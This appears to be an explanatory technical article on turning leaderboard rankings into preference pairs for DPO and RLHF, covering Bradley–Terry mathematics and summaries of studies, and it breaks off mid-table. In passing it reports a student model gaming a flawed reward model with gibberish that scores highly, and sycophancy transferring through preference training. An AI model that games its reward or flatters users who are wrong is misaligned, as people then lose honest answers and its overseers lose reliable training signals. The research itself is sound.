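# Turning leaderboard rankings into preference data for reinforcement learning

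## How a ranking of models becomes a training signal

A large language model first learns to predict text, which is the longest stage of its training, and shorter stages then shape how it answers people. Many developers run one of these later stages on preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen (better) and one marked rejected (worse). Usually a person, a scoring model or another AI system reads both answers and picks the better one, which makes it a judged pair. This reading takes money or computing time. If a public ranking already puts one model above another, a developer can skip the reading by asking both models the same question and marking the higher-ranked model's answer as chosen. This produces a rank-labelled pair, whose label depends only on which model wrote each answer.

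On November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. It had a score of 1,527, while IBM's much smaller Granite 4.1 8B had 1,305. A developer who trusts the leaderboard sends both models the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", labels Gemini's answer as chosen and Granite's as rejected, and does the same for perhaps a hundred thousand other prompts. The label stays the same even if Granite explained the sky more clearly or Gemini got a fact wrong. Training on these pairs makes the student, the model being trained, more likely to write answers like the chosen ones and less likely to write answers like the rejected ones.

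The two scores rest on a great many votes, so this approach has some basis. But those votes were about other answers to other prompts, and it isn't obvious what a student model gains from them indirectly. We can work out much of this with arithmetic, which helps because few published experiments take their order directly from a public leaderboard. Most use a substitute such as model size, assuming that the bigger model in a family is better, but the mathematics is the same in both cases.

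### From votes to scores

The research organisation LMSYS started Arena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, which was later renamed LMArena. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes. By November 2026 the text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. The procedure is still much as *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described it. A visitor types any prompt, the site shows answers from two models side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only afterwards. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

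Averaging each model's wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score and derives from the gap between two scores the chance that one beats the other:

P(i beats j) = e^(ξ_i) / (e^(ξ_i) + e^(ξ_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_j − ξ_i))

ξ_i and ξ_j are the scores of models i and j, and e is about 2.718. To find the scores, a computer starts from a guess and adjusts it to minimize the total penalty over all recorded votes. The penalty for each vote is minus the logarithm of the probability that the current scores give it. This procedure is called logistic regression. Chiang and colleagues also gave less weight to votes on pairs that the site shows often, so that those pairs would not dominate the result.

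The published numbers are these scores on a more familiar scale. Multiplying ξ by about 174 and adding a constant gives a rating R on the scale of chess ratings, where

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that the scores people often call Elo, after the chess system, are Bradley–Terry scores rescaled to the Elo range. Elo counts recent games more heavily, which suits chess players who improve better than it suits a model whose weights never change.

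*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for the method: the comparisons must be an unbiased sample, a chain of match-ups must link every model to every other, and strength must be transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A can be expected to beat C. The last condition is important when turning ranks into labels, because one number per model can't show that a model is excellent in Korean and poor at programming. Fleisig and colleagues found that win rates vary widely between languages, but a rank-labelled dataset applies the overall order to every prompt.

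### From preference pairs to a trained student

The simplest way to use a good model's answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the student learns to imitate them. SFT on a preference dataset would use only the chosen answers. The methods that use both chosen and rejected answers derive from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adds two steps after SFT.

In the first of these steps the developer builds a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its training uses the Bradley–Terry formula again. For a prompt x with chosen answer y_w and rejected answer y_l (w for winner, l for loser), the penalty is

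−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and r(x, y) is the number the reward model gives to answer y. The penalty shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes, only the difference counts: adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. The formula is Arena's, but the competitors are of another kind. In an arena each model is a player, whereas in reward modelling each combination of prompt and answer is one, a distinction that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) examines at length. Arena has millions of votes for a few hundred players. A preference dataset typically has a single comparison for each of its players, so a reward model has to generalise from features of the text.

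In the second step the student writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the student towards higher scores. Left alone, this would drag the student off into whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. So the objective has a brake:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

E means the average over prompts and the student's own answers. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the student from before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π_θ/π_ref) over the student's answers and measures how far the student has moved from the copy. The positive number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

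Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same method, but an AI system supplies the preference labels instead of people. Rank-labelled pairs fit neither name very well. An Arena ranking is based on human preferences, but those preferences were about other texts, and a ranking by benchmark score or model size involves no preferences at all.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution:

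π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

So the ideal student takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

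and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a penalty in terms of the student's own probabilities, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

L_DPO(θ) = −E[ ln σ( β ln(π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β ln(π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

The average E now runs over the preference pairs in the dataset. At the start, the student and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ gives one half, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 per pair. Each training step raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Pairs that the student still ranks in the wrong order affect the update most, while pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely affect it. This is no longer strictly reinforcement learning, since the student generates no answers during training,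 but it targets the same optimum. Most work on rank-labelled pairs uses DPO or a close relative.

*C2-DPO* (2025) describes DPO as a classifier with hard labels, where the target is for the chosen answer to win every time. A pair of answers from models 20 points apart on a leaderboard enters the loss in the same way as a pair from models 400 points apart, so the ranking's measure of confidence is lost.

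### Three ways of building the pairs

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, sort preference datasets by where the answers come from and what determines the label. They identify three common types and build datasets of each type from the same 60,000 prompts.

One way to build preference pairs is to have a single model, often the student itself, write several answers to each prompt. A reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the pair. Huang and Goyal used five answers per prompt.

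Two models each write an answer, and a reward model labels one as better. Huang and Goyal used Google's Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, to write the answers.

The two models write the same answers as before, but the stronger model's answer always counts as chosen. Huang and Goyal name Chatbot Arena as one possible source for this ranking. Arena's November 2026 list puts the two models in the same order, with Gemma 2 9B in 324th place and the version of Mistral 7B they used in 389th.

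The last two datasets contain the same answers and differ only in their labels, so comparing them shows what the fixed order changes. The reward model scored Gemma's answer higher in about 70% of pairs. Always choosing Gemma reverses the reward model's label on roughly 30% and halves the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers, from 0.0203 to 0.0102. A reward model can misjudge quality, but its scores are based on the answers' content, which the fixed order ignores. The students trained on the fixed order also performed worst in Huang and Goyal's tests.

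When a fixed ranking of two models decides which answer is chosen, every consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers comes from the models that wrote them. Their typical length, formatting and frequent phrases all correlate with the label. If one model instead writes both answers and a judge picks between them, the answers come from the same distribution, so any consistent difference must come from the judge's preferences.

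### How often voters disagree with a rank label

Arena's formula gives a first estimate of how often voters would disagree with labels based on rank. When two models are 100 points apart, the higher-rated one should win 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, of decided comparisons. Labels that always favour it would therefore be contrary to the voter's choice in the other 36%.

| Score gap | Example on Arena, November 2026 | Higher-rated model wins | Voters disagree with the label |
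|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | First and second place | 51% | 49% |
| 34 | First and fifteenth place | 55% | 45% |
| 100 | – | 64% | 36% |
| 200 | – | 76% | 24% |
| 222 | Gemini 4 Carbon and Granite 4.1 8B | 78% | 22% |
| 400 | – | 91% | 9% |

The difference between neighbouring places in the top rows means little. If a developer always labelled the first-place model's answers as better than the second's, the labels would be close to random. The order can also be due to chance in sampling. Arena now publishes a rank spread beside each rank, which is the range of places a model could hold given the uncertainty in all the models' scores. It treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap.

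A December update in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the fit counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so these percentages are expected scores that include ties. Suppose a fifth of the votes at a 100-point gap are ties. An expected score of 0.64 then consists of 0.54 from outright wins and 0.10 from ties, and the higher-rated model wins 0.54/0.80, or 67.5%, of the comparisons that aren't ties. The table therefore overstates the disagreement somewhat, but not enough to change the overall conclusion.

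Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed Arena's public voting log from May 2023 to August 2024, keeping only models whose versions never changed. The higher-rated model won 66.7% of the 646,299 decisive votes between models rated at least 20 points apart. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, ran a harder test that included battles between nearly equal models. They took 106,000 Arena battles in chronological order and predicted each one from the ratings up to that point. Their predictions were correct in about 61% of the battles that had a winner.

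In Chen and colleagues' data, 19% of votes on unchanging models were ties and another 17% rated both answers as bad. Out of every hundred votes, roughly 43 went to the higher-rated model, 21 to the lower-rated one and 36 to neither, but labeling by rank assigns a winner to all hundred. Choosing models with a wide rating gap does little to avoid ties, because Tang and colleagues found that they were only slightly rarer even in the most lopsided match-ups. Ties were more common on very easy questions and on highly objective ones, where any competent model gives much the same answer. "Why is the sky blue?" looks like one of these questions, and a dataset full of them teaches the student to prefer one of two equally good explanations.

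A label that disagrees with voters isn't always wrong, since two sensible people can want different answers. Labels that are right two times in three also point the right way on average, which is often enough for a learning algorithm with plenty of data when the mistakes are random and cancel out. But the mistakes in rank labels aren't random with respect to what the student model can see, because the higher-ranked model's answer is always labeled as better, and the student can learn that rule perfectly.

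### What a student learns when authorship decides the label

Call the chosen model C and the rejected model R. For a given prompt, C writes answer y with probability p_C(y) and R writes it with probability p_R(y). Now shuffle a pair and ask which of its two answers, a or b, carries the label "chosen". Either C wrote a and R wrote b, which has probability p_C(a)·p_R(b), or it was the other way round, with probability p_C(b)·p_R(a). So

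P(a is the chosen one) = p_C(a)·p_R(b) / (p_C(a)·p_R(b) + p_C(b)·p_R(a))

Dividing top and bottom by the numerator turns this into

P(a is the chosen one) = σ( ln(p_C(a)/p_R(a)) − ln(p_C(b)/p_R(b)) )

This has exactly the form of the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use, with ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y)) in the place of the reward. The training penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so the best-fitting reward for rank-labelled pairs is

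r(y) = ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y))

plus any constant. Put plainly, an answer earns a high reward if C is much likelier to write it than R is.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, state the same result for data in which one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. Their main dataset is a close substitute for a leaderboard order because the chosen answers come from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. The result rests on a long-known statistical fact that *NAS-X* (2023) sets out in a quite different setting. If a classifier learns to tell samples of two distributions apart, its raw output approximates the logarithm of the ratio between them. Training on rank-labelled pairs therefore estimates such a ratio,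 even when that isn't the goal. *TokenRatio* (2026) calls logistic regression of this kind the predominant technique for estimating these ratios.

Quality appears nowhere in the formula. It gets in only if C's better answers differ from R's in ways that show up in the text, and then it arrives along with everything else that distinguishes the two writers. Putting the reward into the exact solution from above gives the student that DPO aims at:

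π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (p_C(y)/p_R(y))^(1/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", and the constant again makes the probabilities add up to one.

Training can make the student show a trait more often than either C or R does. Suppose β = 1 and answers differ in only one trait, such as whether they end by offering further help. C does this 60% of the time, R 20%, and the student 40% before training. The ratio p_C/p_R is 0.60/0.20 = 3 for answers with the trait and 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 for answers without it. Multiplying the student's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.40 × 3 = 1.2 with the trait and 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.3 without it. Rescaled to add up to one, the student's probability of showing the trait is 1.2/1.5, or 80%. Training has multiplied the student's odds of showing the trait by 6, from 2 to 3 to 4 to 1.

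The student now offers further help more often than C, the model it was supposed to learn from. SFT on C's answers would have moved it towards 60% and no further. DPO on rank-labelled pairs has no such limit, because the student learns only how much more often C shows the trait than R does, not how often C shows it. Had R ended 75% of its answers this way, the same arithmetic would have halved the student's odds and taken it from 40% down to 25%, well below both C and R. The method reduces to imitation in one case, when the student itself serves as R and β is 1. Then π_ref and p_R cancel, and the optimum is exactly p_C.

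Lowering β makes the overshoot worse. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is 6 squared, or 36, and the optimum is 96%. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the multiplier is 6 to the tenth power, about 60 million, and answers without the offer of help practically disappear. A larger β limits how far the student moves, so at β = 2 it would reach only 62%.

If C leads R by 100 points, most of the student's jump from 40% to 80% comes from the hard labels, which treat a moderate leaderboard lead as a certainty. The factor of 6 arises because, among pairs in which exactly one answer has the trait, that answer is C's six times as often as R's (0.60 × 0.80 against 0.40 × 0.20). The loss also allows soft labels, so the developer could set the target probability that C's answer wins to 0.64, matching the 100-point lead, instead of 1. The factor would then fall to (0.64 × 0.48 + 0.36 × 0.08)/(0.36 × 0.48 + 0.64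 × 0.08) = 1.5, and with β = 1 the student would move from 40% to 50%.

Whether overshooting C is harmful depends on the trait. If the trait is getting sums right, overshooting is desirable and is the reason the method can work at all. But the student learns spurious features just as readily. These are properties, such as length or formatting, that predict the label but are not what the training is meant to teach. Huang and Goyal found, for instance, that Gemma's answers contained more emojis than Mistral's. Choosing a leaderboard that corrects for style doesn't help much. LMArena has published the code for its style-controlled rankings, which account for features such as formatting when computing scores. This may well put the models in a better order, but the student trains on the answers, which keep their original style.

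Goodhart's law, as Singh and colleagues word it, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Rank-labelled training uses a model's place on a leaderboard as a measure of quality, and resemblance to C rather than R as a measure of that place. Developers can optimize for the first measure, which can make the ranking a less reliable guide to quality. The student is trained to optimize for the second, and the 80% in the example shows the effect on a small scale. Offering further help may have been a sign of a good assistant at 60%, but at 96% it would be a mere habit.

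In practice, students don't reach these optima. Developers make only a few passes over the data (Huang and Goyal made two and kept the best version from during training), and each pair has less effect as the student learns to rank it correctly. The student also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can't raise the odds of one trait by a factor of 60 million without changing its other behavior. The predicted direction of change seems more reliable than the predicted size. When Blank and colleagues measured sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user who is wrong, the logarithm of the ratio between the chosen and rejected models' rates predicted the student's rate fairly well. This ratio is close to the exact multiplier only for traits that are rare in both models. In the example, the ratio would be 3, while the exact multiplier is 6.

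Training can also make the student less likely to give the answer it was supposed to prefer. The DPO loss depends only on how likely the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely. For example, the loss improves if the chosen answer's probability drops by half and the rejected one's drops to a tenth of its original value. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that both probabilities can fall together during training. The lost probability goes to answers that neither C nor R wrote.

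## Early recipes: trusting the stronger model or asking an AI judge

Developers began training on rank-labelled pairs in 2023. GPT-4 was then so far ahead of the models anyone could download that it seemed safe to assume its answers were better. Other developers preferred to have an AI judge read every answer. The models in these experiments are now obsolete, but the experiments still show what models can and can't learn from each kind of label.

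### Taking the order from a leaderboard

*Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (Xu, Rosset and colleagues, 2023) took its ranking of models from a public leaderboard, AlpacaEval, which few others have done since. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares two models' answers to 805 instructions. GPT-4 beat the older InstructGPT in 95.3% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 83.5%, while ChatGPT beat InstructGPT in 89.4%. On Arena's scale, a win rate of 95.3% would be a gap of about 520 points, more than twice the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Granite 4.1 8B. GPT-4 was both judge and competitor, though few people in 2023 would have disputed the ranking.

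The pairs were cheap to build because InstructGPT's and GPT-4's answers to Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions, were already public. Xu and colleagues only had to collect ChatGPT's. They estimated that using GPT-4 to label five million examples would have cost $150,000.

Their student was LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. They first trained it on ChatGPT's answers with SFT, then applied one of several second training stages. GPT-4 compared each resulting model's answers with those of a LLaMA trained only by SFT on GPT-4's answers.

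| Second stage | Wins against the SFT-only model |
|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-4's answers, one pass | 53.2% |
| DPO with GPT-4 chosen over InstructGPT, one pass | 58.7% |
| SFT on GPT-4's answers, three passes | 62.1% |
| Three passes of SFT, then one of DPO | 66.5% |

One pass of DPO improved the student more than one pass of SFT. But it took 12 hours on the same hardware, against 4 for SFT, so SFT improved the student more for the same computing time. The last row is the strongest evidence for the pairs, because SFT had stopped helping by then and DPO still added four points. DPO worked poorly as a replacement for SFT, however. When Xu and colleagues applied it to LLaMA without any SFT first, the student won only 45.2% of comparisons.

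Xu and colleagues also tried the other two pairings on LLaMA without SFT. GPT-4 over ChatGPT gave 41.6% and ChatGPT over InstructGPT gave 32.8%. They suggest that GPT-4 over InstructGPT worked best because the widest gap gives the cleanest labels. That can't fully explain the results, because ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT was wider than GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT and yet produced the worst student. It seems to have mattered more that GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers. GPT-4 was also the judge, and may have favoured students that had learned from it. Starting with the widest gap and moving on to a narrower one raised the result from 58.7% to 59.8%, a difference of only about nine prompts out of 805.

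The same pairs failed when Xu and colleagues used them to train a reward model. After reinforcement learning against it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm at the time, the student wrote gibberish and lost every comparison. Its garbled recipe for vegan fried rice earned a reward of 34.6, while a coherent recipe from the SFT model earned 22.2. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model had fitted superficial differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT. This fits the earlier result that the best reward for such pairs is ln(p_C/p_R). The training pairs don't determine that ratio for text that neither model would write, and the student can produce such text during reinforcement learning. DPO, by contrast, trains only on answers that the two models gave.

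The rank labels were probably not the only problem with the set-up. With two ready-made reward models from the OpenAssistant project, the student wrote coherent text but won only 25% and 29% of comparisons, down from 37% before reinforcement learning.

At a larger scale, DPO did better than SFT on one of two prompt sets. Microsoft had already trained Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, on GPT-4's answers. More SFT on such answers left its win rate against ChatGPT at about 50%, while DPO on pairs that ranked GPT-4's answers above InstructGPT's raised it to 55%. On the second set, which had 218 prompts, SFT and DPO both reached 51%.

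Intel used a similar recipe for a model it released in autumn 2023. Its "Orca DPO pairs" cover 12,859 prompts. GPT-4 or ChatGPT wrote each chosen answer, and Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat wrote each rejected one. Baselight's *Intel Orca Dialogue Pairs* lists the Llama model as the other source of answers. According to Intel's *Neural-Chat-v3-1*, the company trained Mistral 7B with SFT on a separate Orca-style dataset and then with DPO on the pairs. Intel reports that the model's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which then combined seven benchmarks, rose from 50.3 to 59.1. Because this gain comes from SFT and DPO together, it shows little about how much the pairs contributed.

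The same results show that an average can be a misleading basis for rank labels. A sister model, v3, averaged 7.0 points more than Mistral 7B, but 6.3 of those points came from a single reading test, DROP. Its score on grade-school maths problems fell from 18.1 to 1.2.

Featherless AI's *distilabeled-OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B* explains that Intel's original dataset always assumed the OpenAI models' answers were better. Argilla, a company that makes tools for building datasets, later used GPT-4 to judge Intel's pairs and marked each one as unchanged, tied or swapped. It shuffled the answers first because AI judges can favour whichever answer comes first. Argilla then trained its own model on the filtered set of judged pairs.

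### Taking the order from size and prompts

In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid commercial models and almost all human labels. They used only LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. These had not been trained as assistants, but could act as assistants when given a few example conversations in the prompt. Their rule of thumb was that a larger model with more and better examples gives a better answer. They generated answers to each of 10,000 prompts with five set-ups, ranging from LLaMA 30B with three carefully written examples to LLaMA 7B with a single standard one, and ranked the five answers by this rule.

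The order alone was too noisy to train on, so Kim and colleagues added two filters. The first removed answers with phrases such as "I don't know" and pairs whose chosen answer was suspiciously short. The second used a separate reward model, trained on data from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and kept a pair only if this model also scored the chosen answer higher. Five answers to each of 10,000 prompts allow up to 100,000 pairs, of which about 13,700 remained. Because both filters used the text of the answers, the final dataset doesn't depend on rank alone.

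A reward model trained on the surviving pairs agreed with 65.2% of human choices in a public dataset from Anthropic. One trained on that dataset's own human labels agreed with 71.8%, and picking the longer answer matched 59.4%. Without the Stack Exchange filter, the first model's agreement fell to 63.3%. Without the phrase and length rules it fell to 55.5%, worse than picking the longer answer, so the order was useful only after fairly crude cleaning.

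Kim and colleagues next used the reward model to pick the best of four answers from LLaMA 30B for each of about 20,000 SFT examples, and then to guide reinforcement learning on LLaMA 7B. They called the result ALMoST. Human raters preferred it to Alpaca, which was trained on InstructGPT's answers, 55% of the time, and to Dolly-v2, which was trained on answers written by people, nearly 59% of the time. Against Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, it lost half of the comparisons and won a quarter.

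Kim and colleagues also tested their rule of thumb. GPT-4 judged each set-up against Alpaca in 160 comparisons. LLaMA 30B with five standard examples won 39, while LLaMA 7B with three carefully written examples won 52. The prompt mattered more than a fourfold difference in size, so model size is a safe basis for labels only if both models get equally good prompts. The careful examples were also written to draw longer answers, so length is a likely spurious feature.

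If prompts matter this much, one model can write both answers. In *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) gave the same model two prompts that differed by as little as a word. They used the first to request a harmless reply and the second to request a harmful one, and always labeled the reply to the first as the chosen answer. This method needs neither a ranking nor a judge. In the formula ln(p_C/p_R), C and R are now the same model under two instructions, so its usual length, formatting and vocabulary mostly cancel out, leaving largely the trait that the prompts specify. For this reason, Yang and colleagues kept the two prompts' wording as similar as possible.

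They trained a reward model on the pairs and used it for reinforcement learning on LLaMA 7B. For comparison, they trained another student by ordinary RLAIF, where a model writes two answers to the same prompt and then judges them. The two answers are often too similar to tell apart. In one case, both helped a user smear somebody, and the judge still gave one a 58% chance of being better.

When LLaMA 7B produced the training data, human raters gave RLCD an average of 5.9 for helpfulness and RLAIF 3.1, on a scale where the two scores add up to nine. When LLaMA 30B produced it, the scores were 4.51 and 4.49. RLCD's lead also shrank on the other tasks. Fixing the labels in advance apparently helped when the judge was weak, but most of that advantage disappeared with a stronger judge.

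### Asking an AI judge

GPT-4 was a much stronger judge than LLaMA, and by late 2023 there were many models to collect answers from. Several teams therefore pooled answers from different models and had an AI judge label them.

| Data | Who wrote the answers | Who labelled them | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 17 models, including GPT-4 | GPT-4, by scoring each answer | SFT, then DPO, for Hugging Face's Zephyr |
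| Nectar (2023) | GPT-4, ChatGPT and various open models | GPT-4, by ranking seven answers per prompt | Reward model, then reinforcement learning, for Berkeley's Starling |
| Arena Learning (2024) | The student and several rival models | Llama 3 70B, as judge of simulated battles | SFT, DPO and PPO, for Microsoft's WizardLM-β |
| Tülu 3 preference data (2024) | The student and a pool of open and commercial models | GPT-4o, by rating each answer | SFT, then DPO, for the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 |

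In all four, a weak model can win a pair by giving the better answer. Zephyr's developers, for example, used the highest-scoring of four answers as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one, regardless of which models wrote them. Strong models still win most of the time, so which model wrote an answer still predicts its label, but less reliably than in a rank-labelled pair.

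Arena Learning came closest to using a leaderboard. It imitated Chatbot Arena, with an AI judge in place of the voters, and compared a student model's answers with those of other models. When the student lost, the winning answer became training data.

These teams tested their models in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data, by running DPO on each with identical settings. Llama 3.1 8B after SFT averaged 50.1 over 14 benchmarks before DPO, 51.4 after DPO on UltraFeedback, and 54.0 after DPO on the Tülu 3 data. The Tülu 3 set has about 273,000 pairs, more than four times as many as UltraFeedback, and includes part of UltraFeedback, so size may explain some of the difference. It was also the best of the five datasets for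 each of the eight models tested, which made it a natural point of comparison for later work on pairs from two weak models.

### How good the judges' labels were

Djuhera and colleagues then had an independent reward model score both answers in every pair. In four of the five datasets, including UltraFeedback and Tülu 3, it gave the chosen answer the higher score only 70% to 80% of the time. People scored the answers in HelpSteer, one of these four, so the problem isn't limited to AI judges. Agreement was higher on the fifth dataset, which consists of code. Its rejected answers contain deliberately inserted bugs, so its labels, like RLCD's, follow from how the answers were made.

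Reward models also make mistakes, although a second one led to much the same conclusions. Some of UltraFeedback's labels are more clearly flawed because GPT-4 gave both answers the same score, which makes the choice between them arbitrary.

For comparison, the reward model in Huang and Goyal's experiment agreed with always ranking Gemma above Mistral on about 70% of pairs. The comparison is rough because the answers and reward models were different. Still, having a judge read every answer seems to have improved the labels less than one might expect. AI judges also tend to favour models related to themselves, and more data won't average out this error.

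To find out whether cleaner labels help, Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix, a selection of 190,000 pairs from the five datasets. They favoured pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label. UltraMix is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 set but raised the Llama model's average to 56.0, two points above the Tülu 3 result. They had also removed poor prompts and rebalanced the tasks, so the gain can't be attributed to better labels alone. The largest improvement was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. UltraFeedback had taken some of its prompts from that test, which may have inflated the result, but TruthfulQA accounts for less than a quarter of the two points.

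An experiment with a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, is more informative about the labels. Keeping only the pairs with the largest gaps in reward made the students worse than no filtering. Keeping only the pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label worked better than that. A wide gap in reward is therefore not enough to make a pair useful, even though Xu and colleagues got their best results with the widest gap between models.

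### What came after, and a reward for resemblance

Developers were already moving away from fixed collections of other models' answers. *Direct Nash Optimization Beats Bigger Models with Better Data* compared DPO on UltraFeedback with training in rounds on the student's own latest answers, which GPT-4 Turbo judged. Training in rounds worked better, even though that student went through the prompts only about once, compared with four times for the DPO student. For maths and code, developers of reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 replaced the judge with rules that check whether an answer is correct. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* that such rules are hard to write for tasks like translation or creative writing.

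Their own proposal for such tasks goes back to authorship as a source of labels, but without a ranking. They call it POLAR, for policy discriminative learning, where "policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a model that produces answers. They draw two models at random from a pool of 184, including training checkpoints. The first continues a given text twice (a₁ and a₂) and the second continues it once (b). The reward model sees a₁ as a reference and learns to score a₂, by the same author, above b. For a text x, the penalty is

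−ln σ(r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b))

No model counts as better than another. An answer from Llama is right when the reference comes from Llama and wrong when it comes from Qwen. The reasoning that gave ln(p_C/p_R) for rank-labelled pairs gives roughly the following for a large pool:

r(x, reference, y) = ln( P(y | same model as the reference) / P(y | another model from the pool) )

plus a constant that does not depend on y. With a ranking, the same model is always on top of the fraction, so its habits become a permanent part of the reward. POLAR rewards a habit only if the reference suggests an author who has it.

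Answer quality enters at two later stages, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model on 150,000 prompts, each with three answers ranked by people. The best answer served as the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst. During reinforcement learning, each prompt also has a reference answer, and the student earns a higher reward the more closely its answer resembles that reference. People can write these references or take them from a strong model, but someone then has to decide which model is strong.

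With POLAR's 7-billion-parameter reward model, Llama 3.1 8B's average score on 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 56.3. The best conventional reward model tested, with 72 billion parameters, raised it to 49.6. The comparison favors POLAR because the conventional models scored Llama's answers without a reference answer.

Dou and colleagues also tested how much each part of their method contributed, using a different student, InternLM3 8B, which started at 56.5. A conventional reward model trained on the same human rankings raised it to 59.7. Adding references brought it to 60.8, and pre-training on authorship brought it to 63.2. SFT on the same reference answers did not help, leaving the student at 56.4.

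## Delta learning: a small model's answers over a smaller model's

In most of these recipes, a model stronger than the student wrote the chosen answers. A developer whose student is already among the best has no stronger model to learn from. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the chosen answers needn't be better than what the student already writes. In their view, the student's improvement depends mostly on the quality delta, the average difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers. If a small model answers somewhat better than an even smaller one, a student that beats both can still learn from the difference.

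Let μ(x, y) be the quality of answer y to prompt x. The delta learning hypothesis is that preference training on some pairs with μ(x, y_w) > μ(x, y_l) raises the student above the level of the chosen answers, even though those answers are no better than the student's present level. SFT on the same chosen answers therefore harms the student or at best has no effect. The hypothesis claims only that such pairs exist, so other pairs with a positive delta may not help.

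### A pilot that used Arena scores as a filter

Geng and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers scored by GPT-4, and removed every answer from a model with an Arena score above 1,100 in March 2025. Llama 3.2 3B, the weaker of their two students, scored 1,103. The cut removed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the largest WizardLM, and left 14 models, of which Vicuna 33B was the best at 1,091. They used Arena scores only to choose which models' answers to keep, and still used GPT-4's scores to decide which answer in each pair was better. The pilot therefore didn't test whether leaderboard order could serve as the label.

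| Student | Average before training | After SFT on the chosen answers | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The averages cover eight benchmarks. SFT lowered the larger student's score most on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 78.2 to 59.9. On AlpacaEval 2, a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for the length of answers, the score fell from 24.9 to 8.9. DPO raised both scores slightly. Chance could explain much of DPO's overall gain of 0.6 points, but the 8.4-point difference between DPO and SFT on the same answers is much harder to attribute to chance.

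### Two controlled experiments

To control quality exactly, Geng and colleagues used the number of bold section headings in an answer as a stand-in for it. They asked Llama 3.2 3B for answers with exactly two headings, three headings and so on, then trained the same model on those answers. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer when a prompt asked for bold sections.

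| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
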